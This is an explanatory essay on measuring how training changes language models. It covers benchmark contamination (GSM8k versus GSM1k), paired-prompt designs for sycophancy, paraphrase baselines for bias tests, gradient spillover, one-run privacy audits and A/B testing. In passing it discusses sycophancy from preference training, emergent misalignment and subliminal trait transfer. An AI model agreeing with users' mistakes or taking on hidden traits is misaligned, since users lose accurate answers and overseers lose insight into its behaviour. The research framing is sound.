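GSM8k, the set of school mathematics problems, has been public since 2021, so training data may include copies of it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned a private set of similar problems called GSM1k. If a model does better on the public problems than on equally difficult new ones, its training probably prepared it for the public test.

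The comparison depends on how closely the prompts match. Human annotators each saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang, Da and colleagues discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this and a final quality check. The team then removed more problems so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k, because larger numbers are harder for models. The current version has 1,205 problems.

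They also used crowdworkers to test how closely the new problems matched GSM8k. Crowdworkers who saw four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Other crowdworkers solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. The new problems therefore seem no harder for people, though only 14 people took the timed test.

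The first version of the study reported a gap of up to 13 percentage points between the two sets. In the revised version, the largest gap is 8.0 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, and GPT-4o's is 0.2. The revision also raised the limit on answer length from 256 to 1,000 tokens. Both versions give scores for three models, which show how much the results changed.

| Model | First version: GSM8k, GSM1k | Gap | Revised version: GSM8k, GSM1k | Gap |
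|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-Math-13B | 63.1, 52.9 | 10.2 | 66.0, 59.6 | 6.4 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 64.1, 56.9 | 7.2 | 68.5, 65.0 | 3.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 64.1, 59.4 | 4.7 | 66.0, 63.0 | 3.0 |

All the scores rose, but those on the new problems rose about twice as much, possibly because the old limit had cut off more answers to the new problems before the model reached the final number. The new set also lost 45 problems between the versions, so the limit may not explain the whole change. Although the two sets matched well enough to satisfy human judges, a technical detail of the scoring still affected the comparison.

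Many of the remaining gaps are small enough to be due to chance. For a model that solves about half of the problems, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points. The p-values in the results table are labelled two-tailed but are actually one-tailed. For example, the 3.5-point gap for Yi-34B-Chat is listed with a p-value of 0.03, but the two-tailed value is about 0.06. The largest gaps are much larger than chance would explain under either test. Individual gaps changed considerably when the worked examples in the prompt came from outside GSM8k, although mostly the same model families did worse on the new problems.

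A gap that is not due to chance does not show what kind of training caused it. Zhang, Da and colleagues checked whether models with larger gaps also assigned a higher probability to the GSM8k test problems, as would be expected if the models had memorised the problems. The rank correlation was 0.36, so memorisation may explain part of the pattern. But one of the largest gaps, 7.2 points, was in a version of Mistral that assigned the problems a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model for mathematical reasoning, which may have passed on information about the solutions. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though they assigned the test problems a high probability and their developers had found a few of the problems in the training data.

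The treatment in this comparison is therefore everything developers did that favoured the public test, which could include training on copies of it, collecting similar practice problems, or choosing the checkpoint with the best GSM8k score. Developers may have done some of these things even if the gap between scores on the public and new problems is small. A model that can solve nearly every problem anyway gains little from having seen some of them, and practice on the public problems may also improve its performance on the new ones.

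A more recent comparison used newer models but less closely matched questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) presents a system that writes new test problems, and checks them by hiding one option of a multiple-choice question and asking a model to guess it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed the hidden option much less often on the new problems than on three public benchmarks. The models could have trained on the public questions, or the hidden options in those questions could be easier to guess even for a model that has never seen them. If the other three options are 10, 20 and 30, for instance, 40 is a good guess for the fourth. The study limited the comparison to short or mathematical options, which makes the sets more alike but does not make their options equally easy to guess. According to the paper, some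 of the new problems may also contain such patterns.

### Giving the same prompts to two models

Researchers can check for differences between prompts by trying them on a model that cannot have received the treatment. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8k, and found little difference in performance between the two sets of problems. If the new problems were harder for models in general, these two should have done worse on them. But the check is weak because such early models could probably solve few problems of either kind.

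The same design can show whether training made a model more sensitive to an edit. The researcher gives two prompts, one plain and one edited, to two models, one with the training and one without it. Let y_plain and y_edit be the outcomes on the two prompts, with a for the trained model and ∅ for the untreated one, as before. The quantity of interest is the edit's effect in the trained model minus its effect in the untreated one:

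[y_edit(a) − y_plain(a)] − [y_edit(∅) − y_plain(∅)].

Rearranging the terms gives

[y_edit(a) − y_edit(∅)] − [y_plain(a) − y_plain(∅)],

which is the effect of training on the edited prompt minus its effect on the plain one. Any effect that training has equally on both prompts cancels out. If preference training makes the chat model 20 points more likely to give a wrong answer whether or not the user has suggested it, the result is zero, even though training did a lot of harm.

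The result can also depend on the scale used to measure the change. Suppose adding the user's opinion raises the rate of a behaviour from 5 to 10 percent in the base model and from 50 to 60 percent in the trained model. The last column gives the change in log-odds, the scale Mertens and colleagues used for test scores.

| | Plain prompt | Edited prompt | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
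|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 10% | +5 | +0.75 |
| Trained model | 50% | 60% | +10 | +0.41 |
| Trained minus base | | | +5 | −0.34 |

Training increased the effect of the edit by 5 percentage points but reduced it by 0.34 in log-odds, and both calculations are correct. Ratios also give conflicting answers, depending on which rate is used. The edit doubles the rate of the behaviour in the base model and multiplies it by only 1.2 in the trained one, so the effect is smaller after training. But if we use the rate of *not* showing the behaviour, the effect is larger after training, because the edit cuts that rate by about 5 percent in the base model and by 20 percent in the trained one.

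The comparison gives the same direction on every reasonable scale when the edit moves the two models' rates in opposite directions, or when the range over which one model's rate moves contains the other's. For example, if the edit moves the base model from 45 to 55 percent and the trained model from 40 to 60, training made the edit's effect larger on any scale that keeps the rates in order. The direction can depend on the scale when training has changed the rate on the plain prompt so much that the two ranges barely overlap, as in the table.

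### Choosing a scale

The right scale depends on the question. Percentage points suit someone who wants to know how many users will get a bad answer. In a thousand conversations, the user's opinion adds 50 bad answers with the base model and 100 with the trained one, which is worse regardless of the log-odds.

Log-odds are better for measuring how strongly the opinion pushes the model towards an answer. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. When there are two options, the log-odds equal the difference between their scores, so the same push changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting point. In Shapira and colleagues' idealised account of preference training, a reward that doubles the weight of agreeing answers adds 0.69 to the log-odds of agreement on every prompt, although the change in percentage points depends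 on the starting probability of agreement.

The researcher should calculate the log-odds for each prompt and then average them, since taking the log-odds of an average rate can be misleading. Suppose a user's opinion adds 1 to the log-odds on every prompt in both models. The base model starts at 50 percent on all prompts, while the trained model starts at 2 percent on half of them and 98 percent on the rest, so both average 50 percent. The opinion raises the base model's average to 73 percent and the trained model's to 52 percent. If the researcher calculates log-odds from these averages, the effect appears to be 1.0 in the base model and 0.09 in the trained one, although it was 1 on every prompt in both.

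Log-odds have drawbacks too. Estimating them requires either the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often do not provide, or many sampled answers per prompt. They also give a lot of weight to rare events, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 percent is larger in log-odds than one from 20 to 60 percent, though it might not matter to anyone. Researchers can fix the scale in advance to avoid choosing the one that gives the answer they prefer, and can publish all four rates so that readers can try another.

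### The design applied to sycophancy

Yao and colleagues used a design close to this one in their study of 13 base and post-trained checkpoints. They measured changed answers and shifts in relative preference, which are in effect two scales, so the two measures can lead to different conclusions about what training did.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also supports paired comparisons, since its sycophancy test gives every model the same fixed context and question. It labels each user's claim by whether it is valid, how much is at stake, and how open the question is. These labels help separate sycophancy from justified agreement. Without them, a model that had become better at recognising correct claims might look more sycophantic.

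Using the base model as the untreated one raises two difficulties. First, the prompt formats may differ. Yang and colleagues gave base checkpoints a plain question to complete and later checkpoints a chat format. If the format changes the outcome equally on both prompts, its effect cancels out. But if a model responds more strongly to a user's opinion when the prompt looks like a conversation, that extra effect remains in the result. Giving both models both formats would show how large it is. Second, filtering may leave different prompts for each model. Yang and colleagues removed incoherent answers in which a model had invented its own question, which base models did particularly often.

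The base model may also have already been exposed to the kind of data whose effect is being estimated. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested models on 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. If a base model has already seen the test, comparing it with its chat version measures only what later training added and misses the effect of the earlier exposure. Similarly, if the pretraining data contained conversations with agreeable chat models, the comparison misses their effect on sycophancy.

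### Edits that should not matter

Even a small edit changes more than the feature the researcher has in mind. Replacing "he" with "she" in a medical case changes the wording as well as the patient's gender, and models sometimes change their answers when only the wording changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Compared to What?* that researchers should compare every edit with edits that should make no difference. In the terms used earlier, the treatment has several versions, because there are many ways to write that a patient is a woman and each may affect the answer differently.

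One experiment illustrates the problem with 919 medical exam questions for which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers when the gender was swapped and 14.1 percent when a sentence was merely reworded. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9 percent is not good evidence of gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4 percent of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0 percent after rewording. This difference was significant, but it suggests a much smaller effect of gender than the 7.4 percent does alone.

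Their main baseline is a paraphrase written by another language model. It has to change about the same share of tokens as the edit under study, to within half a percentage point where possible, because larger changes have larger effects. Increasing the share of reworded tokens from 5 to 60 percent raised the rate of changed answers on one medical question from 6 to 14 percent. They also tried a simpler baseline that puts an irrelevant sentence before the case, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."

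For each prompt, they calculate

Δ = d(original, edit) − d(original, paraphrase),

where d measures how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers have moved. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. They then test whether the average of Δ is above zero. Unlike the rate of changed answers, this registers a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95 to 85 percent.

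Yang, Levy and colleagues applied this reasoning to several existing tests of bias.

| Test | What the edits changed | Result against paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| MedPerturb, 100 medical cases | Gender and style of writing | 5 of 120 statistical tests significant |
| Q-Pain, on pain treatment | Race and gender | 4 of the 5 significant effects had a significant counterpart in the baseline |
| DiscrimEval, 70 decisions about people | Gender, race and age | 0 of 14 comparisons significant |
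| Bias in Bios, professors and nurses | Gender | Clear effect, about −0.5 in log-odds |

In MedPerturb, all five significant results came from adding colourful language, such as exclamations, in the smaller of two Llama models. Swapping or removing gender had no significant effect in either model. Compared with the irrelevant sentence, the style edits seemed to have far more influence, but they also changed far more of the text. Repeated sampling was also too lenient a baseline. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but only two of those 14 exceeded the paraphrase baseline.

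The 5 in 120 does not mean that 96 percent of earlier findings were wrong. The 120 tests apply five measures to the same 24 combinations, and in Yang, Levy and colleagues' simulations, three of those measures have little power. On one question, the smaller model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, which leaves almost no room for its answers to vary. With only 100 cases and a strict correction for multiple testing, the study could easily miss moderate effects. The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the baseline too high. For DiscrimEval, the original study used Claude 2.0 and the new one used Llama models, so the new result does not refute the original.

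The method detects strong effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the patient's gender changed 87 percent of the smaller model's answers and 96 percent of the larger one's. Making the patient a year older had almost no effect on the answers.

These tests are also limited in a more basic way, because they measure how much the answers change but not in which direction. Suppose swapping a patient's gender changes 8 of 100 treatment decisions, all from treating to not treating. Paraphrasing the prompt also changes 8, but four in each direction. The gender swap reduces the number of patients treated by eight, while the paraphrase doesn't change it. So a swap can introduce a bias without changing more answers than a paraphrase does.

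For this reason, Yang, Levy and colleagues also use regression to estimate the direction of an effect. In Bias in Bios, they asked two Qwen3 models whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Rewriting the biography to be about a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. But the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 across biographies, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. In the larger model, swapping gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The bias is therefore detectable in the log-odds but has a negligible effect on the answers, and the same problem of scale arises when comparing two models.

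A sycophancy study needs to measure how often an irrelevant sentence changes each model's answers, because training can change how sensitive a model is to wording in general. Suppose adding a user's opinion changes 30 percent of the base model's answers and 18 percent of the trained model's, while adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length changes 20 percent and 5 percent. The opinion then adds 10 points in the base model and 13 in the trained one, so the trained model is less sensitive to wording overall but slightly more responsive to the opinion itself. Without the irrelevant sentence as a baseline, training would seem to have made the model less sycophantic. The study would separate sycophancy from general sensitivity more cleanly if it counted only changes towards the user's answer and subtracted the changes in that direction after the irrelevant sentence.

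A researcher could run a similar check on matched test sets by rewording both the public problems and the new ones without changing the mathematics. If accuracy fell by 6 points on the public problems and by 1 point on the new ones, general sensitivity to wording could explain about 1 point of the fall on the public problems. The other 5 points would suggest that the model relied on the familiar wording of those problems.

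## How shared weights make similar prompts affect one another

When two prompts are more alike, each is a better stand-in for the other, but training on one is also more likely to change the answer to the other. In the earlier example with medical and legal questions, this spillover made a true effect of 20 points look like an effect of 5. For a single small training step, we can calculate how much of the effect a matched comparison hides.

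### One small training step

Let f(x) be the outcome on prompt x, such as the log-odds that the chat model agrees with the user's mistake. The gradient g(x) is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast f(x) rises as that weight increases. A training step that aims to raise f(x) changes the weights by

η g(x),

where η is the learning rate. The model uses the same weights to answer every other prompt x′, so f(x′) changes too. For a small step, the change in an outcome is approximately the inner product of its gradient and the change in the weights. To calculate an inner product, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. This gives

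change in f(x) ≈ η g(x)·g(x),

change in f(x′) ≈ η g(x′)·g(x).

Suppose the two gradients have the same length, ‖g‖, and let c be their cosine similarity. This is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The first change is then η‖g‖² and the second is c times as large, so the difference between the prompts is

η‖g‖²(1 − c).

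If c is 0.9, the control prompt's outcome changes by 90% as much as x's, so comparing the two shows only a tenth of training's effect on x. If c is 1, the comparison shows no effect, however much both outcomes changed. If c is negative, training moves the control in the opposite direction from x, so the comparison overstates the effect.

Researchers match prompts so that the model would handle them alike without the treatment. Such prompts probably also have similar gradients. Better matching therefore reduces the error from differences between the prompts, but usually increases the error from spillover.

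### Many steps in the same direction

The problem gets worse when many training examples teach the same lesson. Suppose the preference data contains 100 medical prompts and the researcher's control is a similar prompt outside the data. All 101 gradients have the same length, and every pair has a cosine of only 0.2. Take as the unit the change that one step on a prompt causes in that same prompt. After one step on each of the 100 prompts, each of them has moved 1 unit because of its own step and 0.2 units because of each of the other 99:

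1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8.

Training moved the control by 100 × 0.2 = 20 units and the treated prompts by 20.8, so the comparison gives an estimated effect of 0.8. With ten thousand treated prompts, the control would move by 2,000 and the treated prompts by 2,000.8, and the estimate would still be 0.8.

The difference-in-differences estimator gives the same answer. Suppose the treated prompts started at 7 and the control at 10, so that they end at 27.8 and 30. The simple difference afterwards is −2.2, which has the wrong sign. Subtracting the starting levels gives

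(27.8 − 7) − (30 − 10) = 0.8.

This estimator corrects for the control's different starting level but not for the spillover. It subtracts the control's change as if that change would have happened without the training, but here the training caused all of it. Checking earlier checkpoints for parallel trends would not reveal the problem, because the spillover begins only when the training does.

The cosine between real gradients varies from pair to pair. If negative cosines were as common as positive ones, most of the spillover would cancel out. Spillover accumulates when the examples share a feature, such as rewarding agreement with the user, and claims that training caused a behaviour are usually about such shared features.

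### How far the approximation goes

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied this kind of analysis to language models. They broke fine-tuning into steps and followed how learning one example changes the model's predictions on others, in both instruction tuning and preference tuning. A language model gives a score to every possible next token, so the single inner product becomes a matrix. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which builds on their result, writes the effect of training on prompt x with answer y as

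change in log-probabilities on x′ = −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y) + remainder.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the three factors normalisation (A), similarity (K) and prediction gap (G). A converts changes in token scores into changes in log-probabilities, taking into account that the probabilities must add up to one. K contains the inner products between the gradients of the token scores on the two prompts. G reflects how far the model's current prediction is from the answer it is learning, so training on an example the model already predicts well changes its predictions little. The formula applies directly to the first token of an answer. Later tokens are more complicated because the model's input then includes the earlier part of the answer.

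The remainder grows with the square of the learning rate, so the formula is accurate for small steps. Adding up many steps requires further assumptions. The prediction gaps shrink as the model learns, so a hundred steps will move the prompts less than the example suggests. This smaller movement does not by itself improve the comparison. If the treated prompts all have the same gap and the cosines stay fixed, each pass over the data moves the treated prompts and the control in the ratio 20.8 to 20, so the control still shows about 96 percent of the treated prompts' change.

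The gradients also change during training, but *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) explains that K stays nearly fixed in sufficiently wide networks with suitable initial weights and small learning rates. For language model fine-tuning, it cites Ren and Sutherland's weaker finding that the relative influence of one example on others remains roughly stable. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) likewise found that K changed in size during fine-tuning but largely kept its direction.

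Gradients at the start of fine-tuning can therefore indicate which prompts' responses are likely to change together, though not by how much. There is less reason to trust them over a whole pretraining run, which starts from random weights. Most developers also use optimisers that rescale each weight's update, so the inner product of two prompts' gradients is only a rough guide even for a single step.

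### Direct, spillover and total effects

Epidemiologists have studied the same problem in vaccine trials, where vaccinating one person can protect others. In 2008, Hudgens and Halloran published influential definitions of these effects. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* describes the effects in terms of coverage, the share of people who receive the treatment. For a language model, let Y(a, p) be the average outcome on a prompt, where a is 1 if that prompt is in the training data and 0 if not, and p is the share of the other prompts that are in the data. In the last column, p is 1 because all 99 other prompts are in the data.

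| Effect | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Y(1, p) − Y(0, p) | 20.8 − 19.8 = 1 |
| Spillover | Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0) | 19.8 − 0 = 19.8 |
| Total | Y(1, p) − Y(0, 0) | 20.8 − 0 = 20.8 |

The total effect is the sum of the other two. The matched comparison, at 0.8, slightly underestimates even the direct effect, because the control receives spillover from all 100 treated prompts, whereas a treated prompt would have received it from only the other 99 if it had been left out.

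Which effect to estimate depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know whether a model memorised their letter needs the direct effect of including that letter, given the rest of the data. Testing the claim that preference training made the chat model sycophantic requires the total effect, which compares a model that went through the whole preference stage with one that skipped it.

The prompts users send matter most for that claim, but hardly any of them appear word for word in the preference data. Preference training can affect the others only through spillover. Machine learning researchers call this generalisation, and it is the reason for training on examples at all. If training generalised perfectly from the treated prompts to the controls, both groups would change by the same amount, and comparing them within the finished model would show no effect.

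### When a single run gives a reliable direct effect

Even and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which spillover does little harm to the one-run design, where a coin flip decides whether each of n examples is in the training data. Even and colleagues define the effect of including an example while leaving the other coin flips as they fell, so their target is a direct effect. The outcome is the negative of the model's loss on the example, and they assume that it lies in a range of width 1. With probability at least 1 − Ce^(−t), where C is a constant, the error of the estimate is of order

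√(t/n) + √(n t α²) + √(n t β²).

A larger t makes the bound wider but more likely to hold. The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. The other two terms bound the error from interference.

α and β limit how much replacing one training example and training again can affect the model's loss on other text. The average loss on new text changes by at most α, and the loss on any one of the other training examples changes by at most β.

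The second term vanishes as n grows only if α shrinks faster than 1/√n. In some well-behaved problems, such as linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, α is of order 1/N, where N is the total number of training examples. Even and colleagues cite a similar result for neural networks with smooth losses and early stopping. When α is of order 1/N, the second term is no larger than the sampling error, because N is at least n.

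A model that fits its training data perfectly has a β of zero, because its loss on every remaining training example is zero before and after the replacement. A model that nearly fits the data has a small β. A model may nearly fit a small fine-tuning set after many passes, but a language model does not nearly fit a large body of text after one pass, since much of that text remains hard to predict. The theorem could still apply to such a language model if its training were stable for some other reason. The paper by Even and colleagues also gives a negative result for models with very few parameters relative to the number of examples.

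The theorem gives little information about the combined effect of many examples. Suppose n is 10,000 and α is 0.0001. Ignoring t and the constants, the first two terms are 0.01 each, so the estimate of the direct effect could be quite accurate if β is small enough. But if each example shifts the average loss on new text by 0.0001 in the same direction, all 10,000 together shift it by 1, which is the full range of the outcome. The estimation error in the theorem grows with √n times α, while the combined spillover can grow with n times α. A training method applies all the examples together, so its total effect can be large even when each example has very little effect.

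More examples can weaken the guarantee if stability does not improve. With α fixed at 0.001 and 1,000 examples, the sampling error and the second term are each about 0.03. With 100,000 examples, the sampling error falls to 0.003, but the second term rises to 0.32.

### Leaks that a one-run audit cannot find

Interference can also hide a direct effect. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, asked how close a one-run privacy audit can get to the true value of ε with the best possible canaries and guesses. Such an audit gives a valid lower bound on ε, but the bound may be far below the true value.

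Their example of interference is an algorithm that outputs only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Anyone who knows all the coin flips but one can work out the last from the output, so the algorithm provides no differential privacy. But the auditor in a one-run audit knows none of the flips, and the total is equally likely to be odd or even whether or not a particular canary is included. The auditor can therefore guess each flip correctly only half of the time. An audit with many runs would find the leak by keeping the other data fixed and adding or removing one canary. Adding or removing any canary reverses the output, which makes the algorithm as unstable as possible, so Even and colleagues' guarantee would not help.

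Keinan and colleagues also describe two ways in which a one-run audit can fail without interference. An algorithm might publish one randomly chosen record, which exposes that record completely but gives the auditor no information about the others. Or it might publish the entire dataset with a small probability p and otherwise publish nothing. In that case the auditor's best expected accuracy is only 1/2 + p/2, because a single run will usually publish nothing. They prove that these two problems and interference together account for the whole gap between the best one-run audit and the true ε.

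Real training is far less extreme than the odd-or-even algorithm, but it also combines the influence of many examples in one set of weights. A one-run audit may therefore give a low result because the canaries obscured one another's effects, rather than because the model protects its training data well.

### Spillover between unrelated subjects

Spillover can reach prompts that seem unrelated to the training data. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on insecure code changed answers about other subjects. Another example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their method. They instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers, which never mentioned the obsession. The student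 sometimes acquired it anyway and named cats when asked about its favourite animal.

According to the same summary, the effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another group later found it in Gemma-3-4B-it.

The gradient argument suggests how numbers could carry a preference for cats. Suppose the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, and the teacher's instruction changes its outputs in roughly the same way as a small change v in the weights would. On a number prompt x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g(x)·v. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

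η (g(x)·v) g(x).

The inner product of this change with v is η(g(x)·v)², which cannot be negative. Each small step therefore moves the student's weights partly in the direction of v, or at right angles to it, whatever the prompt is about. The preference can therefore pass to the student through unrelated text, though this is not guaranteed.

The argument depends on a shared starting model. If the student started from different weights, v would have no particular meaning for it, and we would have no reason to expect training on the numbers to move it towards cats. So the effect should be much weaker, or absent, between models with different origins.

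*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the explanation is right, the amount of spillover depends on which weights the training can change, and measurements from LoRA fine-tuning may not apply to full training. But the spillover would still be real in any model trained with LoRA, so a researcher studying such a model would get a misleading result by using questions about animals as an untreated comparison for training on numbers.

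### Separate runs and different treated shares

The most direct remedy is to compare whole training runs instead of individual prompts. Separate runs share no weights, so training one cannot change another that way. Comparing runs with and without the preference stage gives that stage's total effect, including spillover between prompts. Runs can still affect each other if one model's output becomes another's training data, as in the recipes that Yang and colleagues studied, but developers can avoid this in their own experiments.

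Comparing fully treated runs with untreated runs measures the total effect, but not how much of it is direct and how much is spillover. To separate the two, researchers can borrow a design from vaccine trials. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes two-stage randomisation, which assigns treatments first to groups, such as communities, and then to individuals within them. Researchers usually assume partial interference, meaning that people affect others in their own group but not in other groups. Training runs fit this assumption well.

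For the chat model, the developer would randomly assign each run a share of subjects to include in the preference data, then choose that many subjects at random. The results might look like these invented figures.

| Share of subjects included | Agreement on included subjects | Agreement on excluded subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% |
| Half | 58% | 54% |
| All | 64% | – |

In the runs that include half of the subjects, the direct effect is 58 − 54 = 4 points, the spillover effect is 54 − 40 = 14 points, and the total effect is 18 points. Including every subject raises the total effect to 24 points. A researcher with only one model trained on half of the subjects would find only the 4-point direct effect and might conclude that the preference data had little effect.

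As in other matched experiments, neutral pairs should replace the excluded subjects so that every run trains for the same length of time. A single run can give a precise estimate of the direct effect if it includes many subjects. Estimating the spillover effect requires comparing different runs, with several for each share, so the design needs many training runs.

### Recommender systems that share training data

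Companies face a similar problem when they A/B test a new recommendation algorithm. They randomly assign users to the old or new version, but often train the models behind both on pooled data from the two groups. Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, gives the example of a video platform that ranks videos by a weighted sum of two predictions, the chance that a user will finish a video and the time they will spend on it. If the new version gives more weight to time, it recommends more long videos. The pooled data then contains more long videos, which changes the predictions and therefore the recommendations for both groups.

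The company wants to know how giving everyone the new version would compare with giving everyone the old one. Si calls this the global treatment effect, which corresponds to the total effect when p is 1. But the A/B test compares two groups that both get recommendations from models trained on a mixture of old and new data.

Sharing data can change which method appears best, as well as the size of the difference. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, simulated five methods that repeatedly chose which of 11 items to recommend. The methods had to learn the items' true click rates, which were between 5 and 15 percent, from experience. When all the methods learned from pooled data, those that mostly chose the item that had done best so far performed very well, while two that experimented more did worse. When each method learned only from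 its own choices, one of those two came first and the other rose from last place to second. The methods that experimented less had done well with pooled data because they could learn from the others' experiments.

Jeunen acknowledges that the simulation is much simpler than any real platform and does not show how large the error usually is. He also explains that companies pool their data anyway because it is easier to store in one place and because separating it leaves each model with less to learn from.

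Si's remedy keeps all the data but weights it differently for each version. Suppose half of the users have the new version, and long videos make up 80 percent of the videos they watch and 20 percent of the videos the other users watch. Of 1,000 pooled views, 500 are of long videos, and 400 of those come from the new version. To train the new version's model, each view is weighted by its propensity score (here, the probability that it came from the new version) divided by the share of users who have that version. Each view of a long video therefore gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each view of a short one gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted data contains 800 long views and 200 short ones, which is the new version's own mixture. The old version's model uses weights of 0.4 for long videos and 1.6 for short ones.

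The method requires accurate estimates of these probabilities, and Si tested it only in simulations. A developer that tests two chat models on users and trains both on all users' ratings could adapt it. But the weights must be applied during training, so they cannot correct a comparison after training has finished.

### More distant controls

When separate runs are too expensive, a researcher can choose controls that the training is less likely to affect, which means a smaller c in the gradient formula. If the preference data covers medicine, questions about cooking may be a better control than questions about law. But cooking questions are more likely to differ from medical questions in other ways, so a more distant control reduces error from spillover but adds error from poor matching. Choosing prompts by subject may not be enough, since in subliminal learning, training on one subject changes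 behaviour on another with no obvious connection to it. A researcher with access to the weights can calculate the gradients to check how much the training is likely to affect a control.

Privacy researchers can control this interference because they design the canaries themselves. Keinan and colleagues tested audits of DP-SGD, a standard training method that limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. They used a model with 1,000 weights and canaries whose gradients each affected a single weight. With one canary per weight, the gradients were all at right angles, so the canaries did not interfere with one another. The audit's lower limit on ε averaged 0.49, while the guarantee allowed an ε of 2. With eight canaries per weight, the average lower limit rose to 0.62 despite the interference, because the auditor had more chances to find canaries that were easy to identify.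 Adding still more canaries eventually made the audit worse.

They also proposed an adaptive audit, in which the auditor learns the right answer after each guess and can allow for the canaries already revealed when guessing the rest. In a simplified test with one training step, the ordinary audit got worse beyond five canaries per weight, but the adaptive audit kept improving. Knowing which other units were treated can therefore be an alternative to keeping the units apart.

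*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) proposes the stricter rule that a one-run audit needs at least as many independent sources of noise as canaries. Keinan and colleagues' simplified test suggests that this rule is too strict, because the ordinary audit still worked with several canaries per weight. For audits of real models, *Detectability without Interference* (2026) introduces a method for finding canaries that are easy to detect but interfere little with one another. This method detected more leakage than earlier canary designs, but less than audits with many runs.

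All of these methods are meant to measure direct effects. Choosing distant controls helps much less with measuring the total effect, because small spillovers add up. With ten thousand treated prompts and a cosine of only 0.001 between every pair of prompts, each treated prompt moves by about 11 units and the control moves by 10. The difference is almost exactly the direct effect of 1 unit, but it leaves out about nine-tenths of the total effect.

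### Testing for interactions

Before an expensive run, researchers can do tests to help determine whether spillover is large enough to matter. Bordt and Pawelczyk needed such tests because they ran ten experiments at once while training a single model. They call experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution regardless of which others are in the run. If the ten experiments are independent, one run with all of them and one with none are enough to estimate the effect of each.

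The test starts from a saved checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B and trains it for a few steps with about 1 percent of the data replaced by data from one experiment. It then measures the outcomes of all the experiments. Repeating this for each experiment gives a table showing how training on one experiment's data affects the outcomes of the others. A final run includes the data from all the experiments.

To check that the test could find interactions, the researchers first applied it to benchmarks they expected to be related. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Accuracy was also higher on average after training on all the benchmarks together than after training only on the answers to the benchmark being tested. The ten experiments, by contrast, had small effects on one another's outcomes, and these were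 not statistically significant. The test was unsuitable for the experiment on verbatim memorisation.

The full training run also suggests that the experiments did not disturb the model much. The experiments' data made up 1.8 percent of the tokens, and accuracy on 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions was 55.15 percent, compared with 55.51 percent for the original model. But particular experiments could still have affected one another even though overall accuracy was similar.

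The final run with all the data is an important part of the test because individual spillovers can be too small to detect and still add up, like the 0.2 units from each of 99 other prompts. Even so, a few steps from one checkpoint may not show what happens over a full run. Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend sharing a run between experiments whose outcomes respond to small changes in the data, and advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour. Even when experiments are independent of one another, the items within each one may not be. For example, the benchmark questions in their contamination experiment could have affected one another without affecting the other nine experiments.

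The developer of the chat model could use the same method to choose a control. Starting from the SFT checkpoint, they would run a short preference stage on the medical pairs alone and measure agreement on legal, cooking and other questions before and after. Any subject on which agreement changes is unsuitable as an untreated control. The remaining subjects are safer for estimating a direct effect, but estimating the total effect of the full preference stage would still require a run without that stage.
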